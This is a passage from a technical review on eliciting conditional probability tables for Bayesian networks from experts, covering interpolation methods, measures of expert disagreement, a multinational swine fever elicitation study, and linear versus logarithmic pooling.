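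This table makes InterBeta look better than it is, however. InterBeta with parent weights was closer than ranked nodes on 21 of all 34 tables, but ranked nodes were closer on nine of the 16 polar bear tables. The other 18 are versions of two tables, one on food security and one on pollinators, filled in by different experts or averaged by the researchers. Functional interpolation with beta curves beat InterBeta with parent weights on 31 of the 34. Eleven of those wins are uninformative because they were on versions of the pollinator table, which has only eight rows, and functional interpolation requires all of them. But it also won on 13 of the 16 polar bear tables. It uses more of the experts' answers, so an analyst with time to ask about eight or 16 rows may do better with it, particularly if the table is not very large.

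The weights are a more serious problem because no expert supplied them. A search program tried many values and kept those that brought the computed table closest to the full table, which an analyst using the method would not have. Barons and colleagues, who tested InterBeta in the same way, write that they "pretended" the experts could give perfect weights. The results with weights are therefore the best that the method could achieve. The version without weights is closer to a realistic test because the experts supplied its two rows themselves.

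Even a perfect score would show only that the computed table matches the experts' own. Blomaard and colleagues point out that experts who tire over dozens of rows may answer carelessly, in which case a table computed from a few careful answers could be closer to reality. Their data cannot show whether this happens, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

### Letting experts choose their rows

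InterBeta relies on the two most extreme rows, which are often the ones experts have seen least. In the project table, three of the five experts left the worst row blank. ExtraBeta, which Blomaard and colleagues propose, lets each expert pick a "good" row from the better half of the table and a "bad" row from the worse half. It then interpolates the beta parameters between these rows and extrapolates them beyond.

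The researchers tried every permitted pair of rows on most of the tables, 16 pairs for pollinators and 25 for food security. Many pairs did as well as the best and worst rows, and some did better. The pairs that did badly usually had rows that were too similar to each other. On the food security tables, the errors fell steeply as the gap between the two rows' average outcomes grew to about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, and only slowly after that. If one parent matters far more than the others, as income did for food security, that parent should be in its best state in the good row and its worst state in the bad row. In the simulated tables with no such parent, more than half of the pairs beat InterBeta.

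ExtraBeta would not help the firm. With two yes/no parents of equal weight, both middle rows have a weight of exactly 0.5, so neither counts as good or bad, and only the extreme rows remain. It is more useful for larger tables. If experts pick different rows, the analyst has to complete each expert's table before averaging them, though Barons and colleagues found that the order of these two steps made little difference. No one has tested the idea with live experts, which Blomaard and colleagues name as a next step.

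### A comparison in a working organisation

Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support*, used live experts. At a Brazilian software laboratory they built two networks, one for choosing product features and one for choosing screen designs. They completed each network's tables twice, once with ranked nodes and once with the weighted sum algorithm. In the weighted sum algorithm, for each state of each parent, the expert describes a typical case in which the other parents are in states that go naturally with it. The expert gives the child's probabilities for those cases and a weight for each parent, and the algorithm fills in the remaining rows with weighted sums. For a three-state child with two three-state parents, this takes 15 probabilities instead of 27. The sessions took 93 minutes for six tables and 41 minutes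 for four.

The researchers then described 15 hypothetical cases and compared the most likely outcome in each network with the one the experts expected. The weighted sum algorithm matched the experts on all seven feature cases and six of the eight design cases, while ranked nodes matched them on four of each. The experts expected low value in all three feature cases that ranked nodes missed, but ranked nodes rated two of them high. This may be because a specialist had chosen the weighted maximum for every table in the ranked nodes network for features, which lets one good factor outweigh several bad ones. However, the study compared whole procedures and did not test the formula separately.

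Both versions ranked the features and designs that the teams had chosen near the top, but their probabilities could differ greatly. For one screen design, which the team rejected, the weighted sum version gave a 77% probability of low value and the ranked nodes version gave an 89% probability of high value. The total variation distance between the two versions' distributions, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other, had a median of 0.30 for features and 0.34 for designs. Differences of that size matter when someone multiplies the probabilities by costs or passes them to another part of a network.

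This study is small, with two experts per network, none with more than six years' experience. The expectations also came from the experts, so the study measures agreement with expert opinion, as do the reconstructions by Blomaard and colleagues. It still shows that the method, and the specialist's choices within it, can change the probabilities a lot while leaving the ranking almost unchanged.

### Regression on a few chosen rows

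An analyst can use experimental design to choose which rows the experts answer, instead of fixing them in advance. In *Designing elicitation of expert knowledge into conditional probability tables in Bayesian networks*, Alkhairy and Low-Choy examined how four settings of a statistical model affect how well it predicts where species live. Each setting had three levels, so the table had 81 rows.

A common shortcut, the CPT calculator, starts from the best row, changes one parent at a time, and then adds the worst row, for a total of ten questions here. Alkhairy and Low-Choy compared it with an orthogonal array, a standard design from industrial experiments, which needs only nine. Each level of each parent appears in three of the nine rows, and each pair of levels from two different parents appears in exactly one. But successive questions have little in common, so the expert has to picture a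 new situation each time.

For each row they assessed, the expert first gave a range for the quality of prediction and how sure they were of it, then a best estimate. A Bayesian regression turned these answers into an effect for each level of each setting, and these effects predict the quality of prediction for all 81 rows. The regression uses the range as well as the best estimate, giving more weight to confident answers. Its prior was deliberately uninformative, so the predictions depend almost entirely on the expert's answers.

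The two designs overlapped in two rows, so the expert answered 17 in all. The array's predictions matched about 14 of these and the one-at-a-time design's about 13, a difference too small to mean much, especially with one expert. The array also gave narrower ranges for the effects, and using all 17 answers narrowed them further, by 25% to 52%. The array's score of 14 is less impressive than it looks, because its regression had used nine of the 17 answers. The regression has nine coefficients (a baseline and two effects for each setting), so nine answers leave none over to test whether the model is right.

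A regression of this kind makes its own assumption about how causes combine. It adds effects on the scale of log-odds, which means that each cause multiplies the odds of the outcome by a fixed factor. By expert 1's figures, the odds of a late project are 1 to 9 when nothing has gone wrong. A failed supplier multiplies them by 9, and a scope change by about 3.9. Both together give odds of about 3.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.79:

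| Probability of lateness when both happen | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy-OR | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Regression without interactions | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| The expert's own answer | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The regression is close for expert 2 but still well short for expert 1. Both methods use the same three answers, so the analyst has to ask a group of experts about at least one row in which the causes occur together to find out which assumption suits them.

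## Measuring disagreement among experts

Experts will produce different tables whether they fill in every row or an analyst computes some rows for them. Before combining the tables, the analyst should find out how far apart they are and whether the differences change any result that matters. Analysts can measure dispersion, the spread of experts' answers to the same question, in several ways, but none captures every kind of disagreement.

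### The spread of single numbers

The simplest measure is the range, the distance between the lowest and highest answers. The standard deviation uses all the answers. The analyst squares each answer's difference from the mean, adds the squares, divides by one fewer than the number of answers, and takes the square root. In the project example, the five answers for a scope change alone differ from their mean of 0.41 by −0.11, −0.06, −0.11, −0.01 and 0.29. The squares add to 0.112, dividing by 4 gives 0.028, and the square root is 0.17. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, which for five answers is the distance between the second lowest and the second highest.

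| Row | Answers | Mean | Range | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Supplier fails | 5 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Scope changes | 5 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Both problems | 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.07 | – |

The row for a scope change alone stands out, but one error may explain nearly all of its apparent disagreement. If expert 5 confirms having answered for the complement, the 0.70 becomes 0.30. The row's mean then falls from 0.41 to 0.33 and its standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.045, about the same as in the first row.

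The range depends on only two answers and tends to grow as more experts join, so it is not comparable between a row with five answers and a row with two. The standard deviation does not distinguish a lone outlier from a group split into two camps. If three experts had said 0.30 and two had said 0.60, the standard deviation would be 0.16, almost the same as with expert 5's slip, although the two cases call for different responses. The interquartile range does distinguish them, at 0.30 for the two camps and 0.10 for the outlier, but only because it ignores the outlier. A firm that used only the interquartile range might never have called expert 5.

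The last row has only two answers, too few for its standard deviation of 0.07 to show that the experts agree about as well there as elsewhere. If only two of the five experts had answered the question about a scope change alone, six of the ten possible pairs would have had a standard deviation of 0.07 or less, because those pairs leave out expert 5.

### Small probabilities

All three measures treat a gap of 0.05 as the same size anywhere between 0 and 1. Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, show why this can mislead. In their example network, a fire or tampering can set off an alarm, the alarm makes people leave the building, and somebody may report the evacuation. Given a report but no smoke, the probability of tampering is 0.50. Lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047, or raising the initial probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036, is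 enough to increase it to 0.65. Two experts who differ by half a percentage point on false reports could therefore differ by 15 points on the probability of tampering.

The remedy is to measure differences in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its complement, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Moving from 0.10 to 0.15 changes the log-odds by 0.46, while moving from 0.40 to 0.45 changes them by only 0.21. Chan and Darwiche prove that when an analyst changes an entry for a yes/no variable, the log-odds of any result change by no more than the log-odds of the entry, whatever the network looks like:

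|L(new result) − L(old result)| ≤ |L(new entry) − L(old entry)|

Plain differences have no such limit. In another of their examples, lowering an entry from almost 0 to exactly 0 changes a result from 0.50 to 0.

In the project table, the standard deviations of the log-odds are 0.35, 0.23, 0.71 and 0.86, so on this scale the experts disagree most about the last row, which had looked settled. For a project with both problems, expert 1 gives odds of 19 to 1 of finishing late, and expert 2 gives less than 6 to 1. Their chances of finishing on time are therefore 5% and 15%. This threefold difference matters to a manager deciding whether to promise the original date, but hardly matters if the manager has already given up on that date.

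The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so a single answer of either makes the measure useless, and nearly half of the probabilities in the oesophagus network were 0 or 1. The log-odds scale also magnifies differences among tiny probabilities. It puts 0.001 and 0.01 more than 50 times as far apart as 0.40 and 0.41, yet few experts can reliably tell one chance in a thousand from one in a hundred. It is best to calculate the spread of both the probabilities and their log-odds, and to look into any row that stands out on either.

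### Whole rows

When a child node has more than two states, disagreement should be measured across the whole row of probabilities. Suppose again that the project can finish on time, slightly late or very late. Two experts both give "on time" a probability of 0.40, but one gives "slightly late" 0.50 and "very late" 0.10, and the other does the reverse. Comparing only the "on time" probabilities would show perfect agreement. Checking whether the experts have the same most likely state is also crude, because it ignores how probable each expert thinks that state is. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023), which compares machine learning models, describes three models that favour the same class, two with a probability of 0.99 and the third with 0.2.

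The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Blomaard and colleagues used to compare computed tables with experts' own, suits that job better than this one. Its value depends on which row comes first, and no expert's row has a claim to come first. It is also infinite if one expert rules out a state that the other thinks possible. The Hellinger distance avoids both problems:

H = √(1 − sum over child states of √(P × Q))

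Here P and Q are the two experts' probabilities for a state. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.39 for the two experts above.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence also works for a larger group. The analyst averages the experts' rows, calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each expert's row from that average, and takes the mean of these divergences. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) uses it for a committee of any size, alongside a simpler alternative that averages the divergences between all pairs. For the two experts above, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.15, out of a maximum of 0.69. For the five answers about a scope change alone, it is 0.046, and correcting expert 5's slip lowers it to 0.004. The maximum rises with the number of experts, so rows with different numbers of answers are again hard to compare.

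These divergences ignore the order of the states. If one expert is nearly sure of "on time", the divergence is the same whether the other is nearly sure of "slightly late" or of "very late". If the order matters, the analyst can also give each state a typical delay in days and compare the experts' expected delays.

### Disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty

The measures so far compare best guesses. Each expert may also be unsure, and the two kinds of spread call for different responses. If every expert states a mean and a standard deviation, and the analyst gives them equal weight, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the combined distribution splits into two parts:

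total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The second part divides by the number of experts rather than by one fewer. In *bayprior*, a description of software for clinical trials, Penn (2026) invents a case in which two clinicians estimate the proportion of patients who will respond to a drug. One gives a mean of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the other 0.42 with 0.10. The average of their own variances is 0.0082 and the variance of their means is 0.0036, so about 30% of the total variance comes from disagreement.

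If each of the firm's experts had a standard deviation of 0.10 for the effect of a scope change, disagreement would make up 69% of the total variance with expert 5's slip and 14% after the correction. Most of the remaining variance would be the experts' own stated uncertainty, which more discussion among the five would do little to reduce. To reduce it, the firm would need evidence that none of them has yet.

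Disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty are poor substitutes for each other. Central banks survey economic forecasters who state probabilities for several possible outcomes. Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that the same statistics, such as the standard deviation or the interquartile range, can measure both each forecaster's uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. In the European Central Bank's survey, the two hardly rise and fall together, so disagreement is not a useful proxy for uncertainty there. Boero, Smith and Wallis found that forecasters in a Bank of England survey differed greatly in how uncertain they professed to be, and that the same people tended to remain the more uncertain ones. An unusually wide range may therefore be a habit, and the analyst should compare it with the same expert's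 ranges in other rows.

The overlap of two experts' distributions reflects both kinds of spread at once. Penn measures it with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 0 if the distributions do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. For two normal curves with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

BC = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(m₁ − m₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

This formula gives the two clinicians an overlap of 0.79. Expert 3's 0.30 and expert 5's original 0.70 would have an overlap of 0.41 if both had standard deviations of 0.15, and almost none if both had 0.05. Penn warns that when the overlap is low, combining the experts' estimates may hide a real disagreement that the analyst should report separately.

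However, a single figure for overlap can be hard to interpret. Two experts with the same best guess and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.15 overlap by 0.77, slightly less than the clinicians, who disagree about the response rate itself. Two experts who both report knowing nothing overlap completely.

An expert can also give consistently higher or lower probabilities than the others across a whole table. Setting aside expert 5's slip, expert 4 gives the highest probability of lateness in each of the first three rows. With the last row held at 0.90, the five experts' tables give overall probabilities of lateness between 0.25 and 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.041. Treating the disagreements in different rows as unrelated would give a standard deviation of only 0.027, because high answers in some rows would often be offset by low answers in others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity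 Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) avoids this error by fitting a beta distribution to each expert's stated range and drawing all the values in each run of the model from one expert's distributions. The results keep both the spread between experts and each expert's own uncertainty.

### Agreement on order

Experts who give very different probabilities may still agree on which row of a table makes a bad outcome more likely. An expected ordering between rows is called dominance. For example, a worse cause should never make the bad outcome less likely. Druzdzel and van der Gaag observe that experts can usually state orderings with conviction but are uncomfortable giving exact numbers. They also point out that contradictory orderings are easy to detect. The analyst then has to find out whether the contradiction is within one expert's answers or between two experts.

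In the project table, dominance requires that either problem alone make lateness at least as likely as no problem does, and that both together make it at least as likely as either alone. The answers expert 5 originally gave meet this requirement, since 0.70 for a scope change is well above 0.15 for neither problem. Comparing how the experts rank the two problems does reveal the slip, because the other four all think a failed supplier is worse than a scope change, and expert 5 reversed that order. The model doesn't require either order, so a reversal is a reason to ask the expert about it, not proof of a mistake.

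Experts can agree on which of two probabilities is higher but disagree on how much higher it is. For example, one expert may think a failed supplier raises the probability of lateness from 0.10 to 0.15, while another thinks the increase is from 0.10 to 0.90.

### Thirty-eight experts on swine fever

Van der Gaag and colleagues measured agreement on the numbers and their order for a network that helps vets detect classical swine fever, a viral disease whose early signs are easily mistaken for those of other illnesses. The network has 32 variables and more than 1100 probabilities. One Dutch expert supplied all the probabilities, but the builders meant the network to be used across the European Union. Between December 2006 and May 2007 they put 12 of the questions to 38 pig experts, from practising vets to researchers, at meetings in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Great Britain, Italy and Poland.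 The experts marked their answers on the same scale of words and numbers the oncologists had used.

The published results cover six of the probabilities, and the researchers report similar findings for the other six. Four concern tear marks, a sign of an eye inflammation, in a pig with early swine fever. They differ in which other infections the pig has. Two concern snivelling in a pig with or without an infection of the mucous membranes in its upper airways. The ranges, means and standard deviations cover the 30 to 32 numerical answers to each question from outside the Netherlands:

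| Sign and condition | Dutch expert | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear marks, no other infection | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Tear marks, gut infection | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Tear marks, respiratory infection | 0.66 | 0.10 to 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Tear marks, both infections | 0.66 | 0.20 to 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Snivelling, mucous infection | 0.20 | 0.26 to 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
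| Snivelling, no mucous infection | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The experts' answers differed widely. In *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, an earlier report of the study, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues divided the scale into tenths and found that the most popular tenth held only 27% to 47% of the answers to each question. The Dutch expert's answer was below that tenth every time, and for snivelling it was below every answer from the other countries. This expert had worked on the network for over two years and could ask about unclear questions, whereas the others saw a handful of questions during a single meeting.

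Part of the spread came from differences between countries. The researchers used an analysis of variance, which tests whether group means differ by more than the spread within groups would explain, and rejected equal country means for every probability except snivelling with a mucous infection. When they compared the countries in pairs, all the significant differences concerned tear marks and involved one country, labelled C. For a pig with no other infection, C's mean was 0.21, while the other countries' means lay between 0.56 and 0.75. Most countries had only three to seven experts answering a question, so the tests could easily have missed other differences.

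Van der Gaag and colleagues suggest two main explanations for country C. Its experts said that their country had no swine fever, so they may have found the questions hard. They may also have given the probability of the complement because of the loose translation mentioned earlier, which a native speaker noticed in a recording of the meeting. The second explanation fits the size of the gap, since subtracting C's mean from 1 gives 0.79 for the first question and 0.73 for a respiratory infection, close to the other countries' estimates.

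The order of C's answers counts against this explanation, though. C's means rise from 0.21 with no other infection to 0.24 with a gut infection, 0.27 with a respiratory infection and 0.43 with both, which is the order the researchers expected. If all of C's experts had answered for the complement, their answers would mean that further infections make tear marks less likely. Perhaps only some of them misunderstood. The means come from five or six people, too few to settle the matter.

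Answers that lie close together also need scrutiny. Country A's five answers to the first question all fell between 0.60 and 0.80. These experts may have had similar experience, but the researchers note that someone may also have said aloud that the sign was quite likely. A small standard deviation is good evidence of agreement only if the experts answered independently.

The experts agreed much more on the order of the probabilities. For tear marks, the researchers expected the probability to be lowest with no other infection, higher with a gut infection, higher still with a respiratory infection and highest with both. Of the 29 experts who gave all four numbers, 18 (62%) followed that order. Random ordering without ties would produce it only one time in 24. For snivelling, 28 of 29 experts (97%) gave a higher probability with the mucous infection than without it, though this would happen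 half the time by chance. Some experts circled words on the scale instead of marking a number. Three of the five who did this for all four tear-mark questions followed the expected order, as did all five who did it for snivelling.

Most of the violations were small. In six of the 11 incorrect tear-mark series, the expert moved in the right direction from the previous answer but by the wrong amount, for instance by lowering the probability too much when going from a respiratory to a gut infection. Van der Gaag and colleagues suspect that the experts anchored on their first answer. The first answers differed because the experts' experience differed, and the later answers moved from there in mostly sensible directions.

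They conclude that order is more robust than numbers, and that modellers should make sure their tables respect it. This seems right, although the comparison is biased towards order, because ordering four items gives experts much less room to differ than estimating four numbers. Rohmer reports related experiments on learning a table from scarce data, in which adding experts' knowledge of such orderings gave better estimates than a prior alone, even when some of the orderings were wrong.

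Van der Gaag and colleagues also advise asking experts to agree on the order first, then presenting the questions in that order, with a reliable figure as the first anchor if one exists. This would prevent most of the violations, but once experts have had to follow an order, answers that respect it no longer show that they understood the questions. An analyst who wants to use dominance as a check should collect some answers before discussing the order.

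### Error or different knowledge

Analysts often treat spread in experts' estimates as error and try to remove it. For example, *Evaluation of the high-quality development of graduate education in mining engineering* takes a weighted average of experts' scores "to minimize the influence of individual subjectivity". Averaging is reasonable if the experts are all estimating the same quantity and their errors are independent, because the errors then partly cancel. Some spread is plainly error, such as Expert 5's slip and any answer in the swine fever study that resulted from a bad translation.

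But experts may also differ because they have seen different things. The earlier swine fever report notes that pigs in the Netherlands may really differ from those elsewhere in housing, feed and health. If so, the average of the Dutch and foreign answers would not describe the pigs in any country, and the network would need another parent variable. Similarly, if expert 5 had meant the 0.70 because they had experienced a more drastic kind of scope change, the firm should have split "scope changes" into two states. *Expert Elicitation* (2016), a health research conference abstract, also suggests that differences between experts may explain variation in their answers, and that the effect depends on whether the experts have observed the quantity or must predict it.

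Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) provide the best evidence on whether differences between experts are just noise, in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*. They used 49 studies in which experts had answered seed questions, whose answers the analysts knew or later learned. If differences in performance were due to luck, randomly swapping answers between the experts in a panel should leave the pattern of scores much the same. For each study, they therefore created and scored 1000 shuffled panels, in which the answers to each question were randomly dealt out among made-up experts. By chance, about 2.5 of the 49 real panels should have had an average accuracy score above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. In the published version, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), they also reject pure luck on several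 other measures.

Some experts are better than others, but not every divergent answer reflects knowledge. On a simple test of statistical accuracy, only 133 of the 516 experts were not clearly miscalibrated. Much of the disagreement is error, and because that error is spread unevenly among the experts, averaging cancels less of it than one might hope. The seed questions were also mostly about measurable quantities, and experts may differ in other ways when they judge probabilities for a table.

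Agreement among experts is weak evidence that they are right. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) studied 40 panels with 698 experts and checked, among other things, whether experts' 90% ranges caught or missed the true values together. Across all the panels, an expert's agreement with the others in this sense had almost no relation to that expert's accuracy (the average correlation was −0.08). The experts who agreed with the rest tended to be the better ones in panels whose members were mostly accurate, and the worse ones in panels whose members were mostly inaccurate. Without known outcomes, an analyst cannot tell which kind of panel they have.

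Some disagreements should therefore stay visible. Sahlin, Helle and Perepolkin (2020), in *This Is What We Don't Know*, give the example of a pest that one expert thinks is present with a probability of 5% and another with 95%. Combining these into one figure would hide that the analyst knows less than if both experts had said 10%. The paper suggests keeping the experts' networks as alternative models. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, likewise calls large differences "not necessarily bad news", since they may reflect schools of thought that are best analysed separately.

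Written reasons help distinguish a mistake from a difference of opinion. Murray and colleagues ask each expert to write a reason for every estimate, then focus the discussion on the entries with the most disagreement. They use the median, which an outlier affects less than the mean, until the experts revise their estimates. In the row for a scope change alone, the median is 0.35 and the mean is 0.41. A sentence of explanation from expert 5 would probably have revealed the mistake without a meeting.

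### Deciding which disagreements to pursue

Experts' time is short, so an analyst should spend it where the disagreement affects a result. The three things to consider are the spread of a row, the number of answers in it, and its influence on the results that the decision maker needs. The analyst can go through the table as follows:

1. For each row, note the lowest and highest answers. If the row has fewer than three answers, widen the interval with a value from a shortcut method such as noisy-OR.
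2. Run the network with each end of the interval in turn, for every result that matters, including those for cases in which the parents' states are known.
3. If no result changes enough to alter a decision, keep the combined figure and record the spread.
4. If a result does change and the row has few answers, ask the remaining experts. If it has enough answers, ask the outliers whether they read the question correctly, then hold a discussion. If the experts still disagree, carry both views through the model.

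The minimum of three answers is a judgement, and a larger panel would justify a higher one. For the project, noisy-OR gave 0.65 and 0.74 for two of the experts who had skipped the last row, so 0.70 is a fair lower end for it. In this table the movements come from changing one row at a time:

| Row | Answers | Standard deviation | Movement in overall probability of lateness | Movement if both parents' states are known |
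|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.10 |
| Supplier fails | 5 | 0.06 | 0.021 | 0.15 |
| Scope changes, original answers | 5 | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.40 |
| Scope changes, corrected | 5 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| Both problems, 0.70 to 0.95 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.25 |

Expert 5's answer is the first to check by any standard. Correcting it lowers the overall probability of lateness from 0.312 to 0.293, which reverses the decision if the firm books extra staff when that probability exceeds 0.30. After the correction, the row for projects with neither problem has the most influence on the overall forecast, because more than half of all projects fall into it. That row also has the smallest standard deviation, so an analyst who ranked rows by spread alone would have left it until last.

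Lowering the thin row from 0.90 to 0.70 changes the overall probability of lateness by only 0.012, but it lowers the forecast for a project known to have both problems by the full 0.20. The firm should ask experts 3, 4 and 5 about this row if it intends to use the network for projects in trouble, but it doesn't need to if it only wants the overall probability for planning.

Chan and Darwiche proved a limit on how much changing one entry can change a result. In their fire alarm example, raising the probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 changes its log-odds by 0.62. The probability of fire, originally 0.029, must therefore end up between 0.016 and 0.053, and a full calculation gives 0.021. If even the worst case within such limits would not affect a decision, the analyst can skip the row. This can shorten the work in a network with hundreds of entries, because finding the limit does not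 require running the network. The limit applies to a change in one entry of a yes/no variable, so the effect could be larger if an expert's estimates are high or low throughout the table. Running the network with each expert's whole table will show whether it is.

Later reviewers of the network need to know how many answers each row is based on, as well as how widely those answers vary. Barons and colleagues found that the number of experts was reported for only about half of the models they examined that used experts for the probabilities.

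## Combining experts by discussion, by averaging or in separate runs

After the analyst has cleared up slips and misreadings, the experts will still give different numbers, but a Bayesian network takes only one number per table entry. The experts can discuss their estimates and agree on a single table, or the analyst can combine their tables with a formula. The analyst can also run the network once with each expert's table and combine the results. The same estimates can lead to quite different forecasts depending on the method.

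### An agreed table

Experts often disagree for reasons that discussion can uncover but a formula cannot. If expert 5 gave the probability of the complement by mistake, every average will include the error, while a short conversation would remove it. A meeting also lets someone who has seen an unusual case describe it to the others.

SHELF makes agreement easier because the experts only have to settle on what its rational, impartial observer would believe, which need not match any expert's own view. Suppose expert 5 has seen scope changes wreck a schedule. Expert 5 could still believe 0.70 and the other four 0.30 to 0.40, while all five accept that the observer would settle on about 0.40 and allow some chance of a much higher value.

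The main objection to discussion is group pressure. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, collected estimates of American steel flows from eight experts and combined them with a formula. They warn that when a group decides, strong personalities can dominate, the group can become overconfident or drift to an extreme, and some members conceal their real views. People who know something the others don't are also often bad at explaining it, which undermines one of the main reasons for meeting. SHELF reduces these risks by collecting private judgements first. Asking for an impartial observer's view also helps, because nobody has to admit to having been wrong.

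Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared discussion with averaging while planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. They asked three consultants ten questions about the disease and its diagnosis, to which they already knew the correct answers. The consultants first answered alone, then met and agreed on a distribution for each question. The researchers also averaged the private answers, once with equal weights and once with Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. For each question, they calculated the Cooke weights from the other nine.

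| Score | SHELF | Cooke's model | Equal weights | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the central estimate (lower is better) | 18.8 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 2939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 34.9 | 36.3 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

SHELF had the best logarithmic and quadratic scores, which assess the whole distribution. Cooke's model gave the most accurate central estimates. Expert 1's very large squared error probably comes from four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of a percentage. On those questions, Expert 1's answers were far from the other two experts' answers, and all three experts' answers moved closer together after they talked.

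This is evidence for discussion, but it doesn't show that experts need to agree. The formulas combined only the experts' first, private answers, whereas the SHELF distributions came after the experts had seen one another's answers and reconsidered. Under the IDEA protocol, experts also discuss and then answer a second time in private, but Williams and colleagues did not try pooling such second answers. Their panel also had only three members, two of whom had helped write the grant application for the trial.

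The SHELF distributions tended to be narrower than the pooled ones, either because the experts had learnt from each other or because the group had made them overconfident. Their better scores on the ten questions suggest learning, but ten questions are too few to be sure. Nobody could check the distributions for the quantities that the trial was meant to measure.

Reaching agreement also takes time for every entry and is not always possible. Williams and colleagues note that a group with two rival hypotheses may settle on two distributions, which the analyst must then use separately or combine by formula.

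### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Pooling means combining several experts' probabilities by a formula. The linear pool is a weighted average:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Here Pᵢ is expert i's probability for a state and wᵢ is that expert's weight, and the weights add up to one. The logarithmic pool multiplies instead of adding:

P = P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ × … × Pₙ^wₙ / Z

Z is the sum of these products over all the child's states, so that the row still adds up to one.

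Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 0.01, another gives it 0.30, and the two have equal weight. The linear pool is their average, 0.155. The logarithmic pool uses the geometric means for the event, √(0.01 × 0.30) = 0.055, and for its complement, √(0.99 × 0.70) = 0.832. Dividing the first by their sum gives a pooled probability of 0.055 / 0.887, or about 0.06.

The linear pool barely changes when the lower answer gets even smaller. If the first expert had said 0.0001 instead of 0.01, it would still give 0.15, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.06 to 0.007. That sensitivity helps if the first expert has good reason to think the event nearly impossible, but does harm if the expert just wrote down a very small number. One expert who answers 0 forces the logarithmic pool to 0 whatever the others think. Williams and colleagues chose the linear pool partly for this reason,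 and note that the logarithmic pool cannot produce a combined distribution if two experts' distributions don't overlap. An analyst using a logarithmic pool would therefore have to replace answers of 0 and 1 with something like 0.001 and 0.999, and the choice of replacement values would affect the result.

The logarithmic pool can also change a probability on which the experts agree. In the three-state version of the project table, two experts both gave "on time" a probability of 0.40 but divided the other 0.60 differently. One gave "slightly late" 0.50 and "very late" 0.10, and the other gave the reverse. The linear pool keeps "on time" at 0.40, but the logarithmic pool raises it to 0.47 only because the experts disagree about the other two states. If the firm had merged those states into a single "late" state before pooling, the logarithmic pool would also have given 0.40.

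The logarithmic pool has the advantage of giving the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. If the experts who answered 0.01 and 0.30 learn something that multiplies the odds of the event by ten, their probabilities become 0.09 and 0.81, and the linear pool of these is 0.45. Pooling linearly first, to 0.155, and then applying the evidence gives 0.65. The logarithmic pool gives 0.40 either way. This matters for a network that people use to reason backwards from symptoms, where evidence arrives all the time.

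For most entries, the choice between the linear and logarithmic pools makes little difference. In the row for a scope change alone, both formulas give 0.41 with expert 5's original answer, so the logarithmic pool does not protect against that kind of outlier. In the row where both things go wrong, they give 0.90 and 0.91. The linear pool seems the better default for filling in tables, because experts sometimes write zeros and child states sometimes get merged. Rows about rare events are worth computing with both formulas.

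Analysts also use these formulas to pool whole distributions, for instance when each expert gives a range for an entry. Equal weighting can then produce a curve with two humps. One of the trial's parameters had high density near 0.8 and near 1 but little at 0.9, which Williams and colleagues found implausible as a description of one person's beliefs. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, see the two humps as an advantage because they preserve the disagreement between experts. The humps matter when the analyst reports how uncertain an entry is, but they don't affect a single forecast from the network, which uses only the average of the distribution.

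Analysts set the experts' weights in several ways. Shaffer and Voicu, who estimate how well a company's security controls stop attacks, multiply each expert's answer by the expert's rating of their own expertise. They admit that this arithmetic isn't valid, because the ratings are only ranks, but use it as a practical compromise. Other analysts count citations or ask the experts which of them should get the most weight. According to Dong and colleagues, critics say that such methods often exclude people from industry and give inaccurate results.

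### Cooke's classical model

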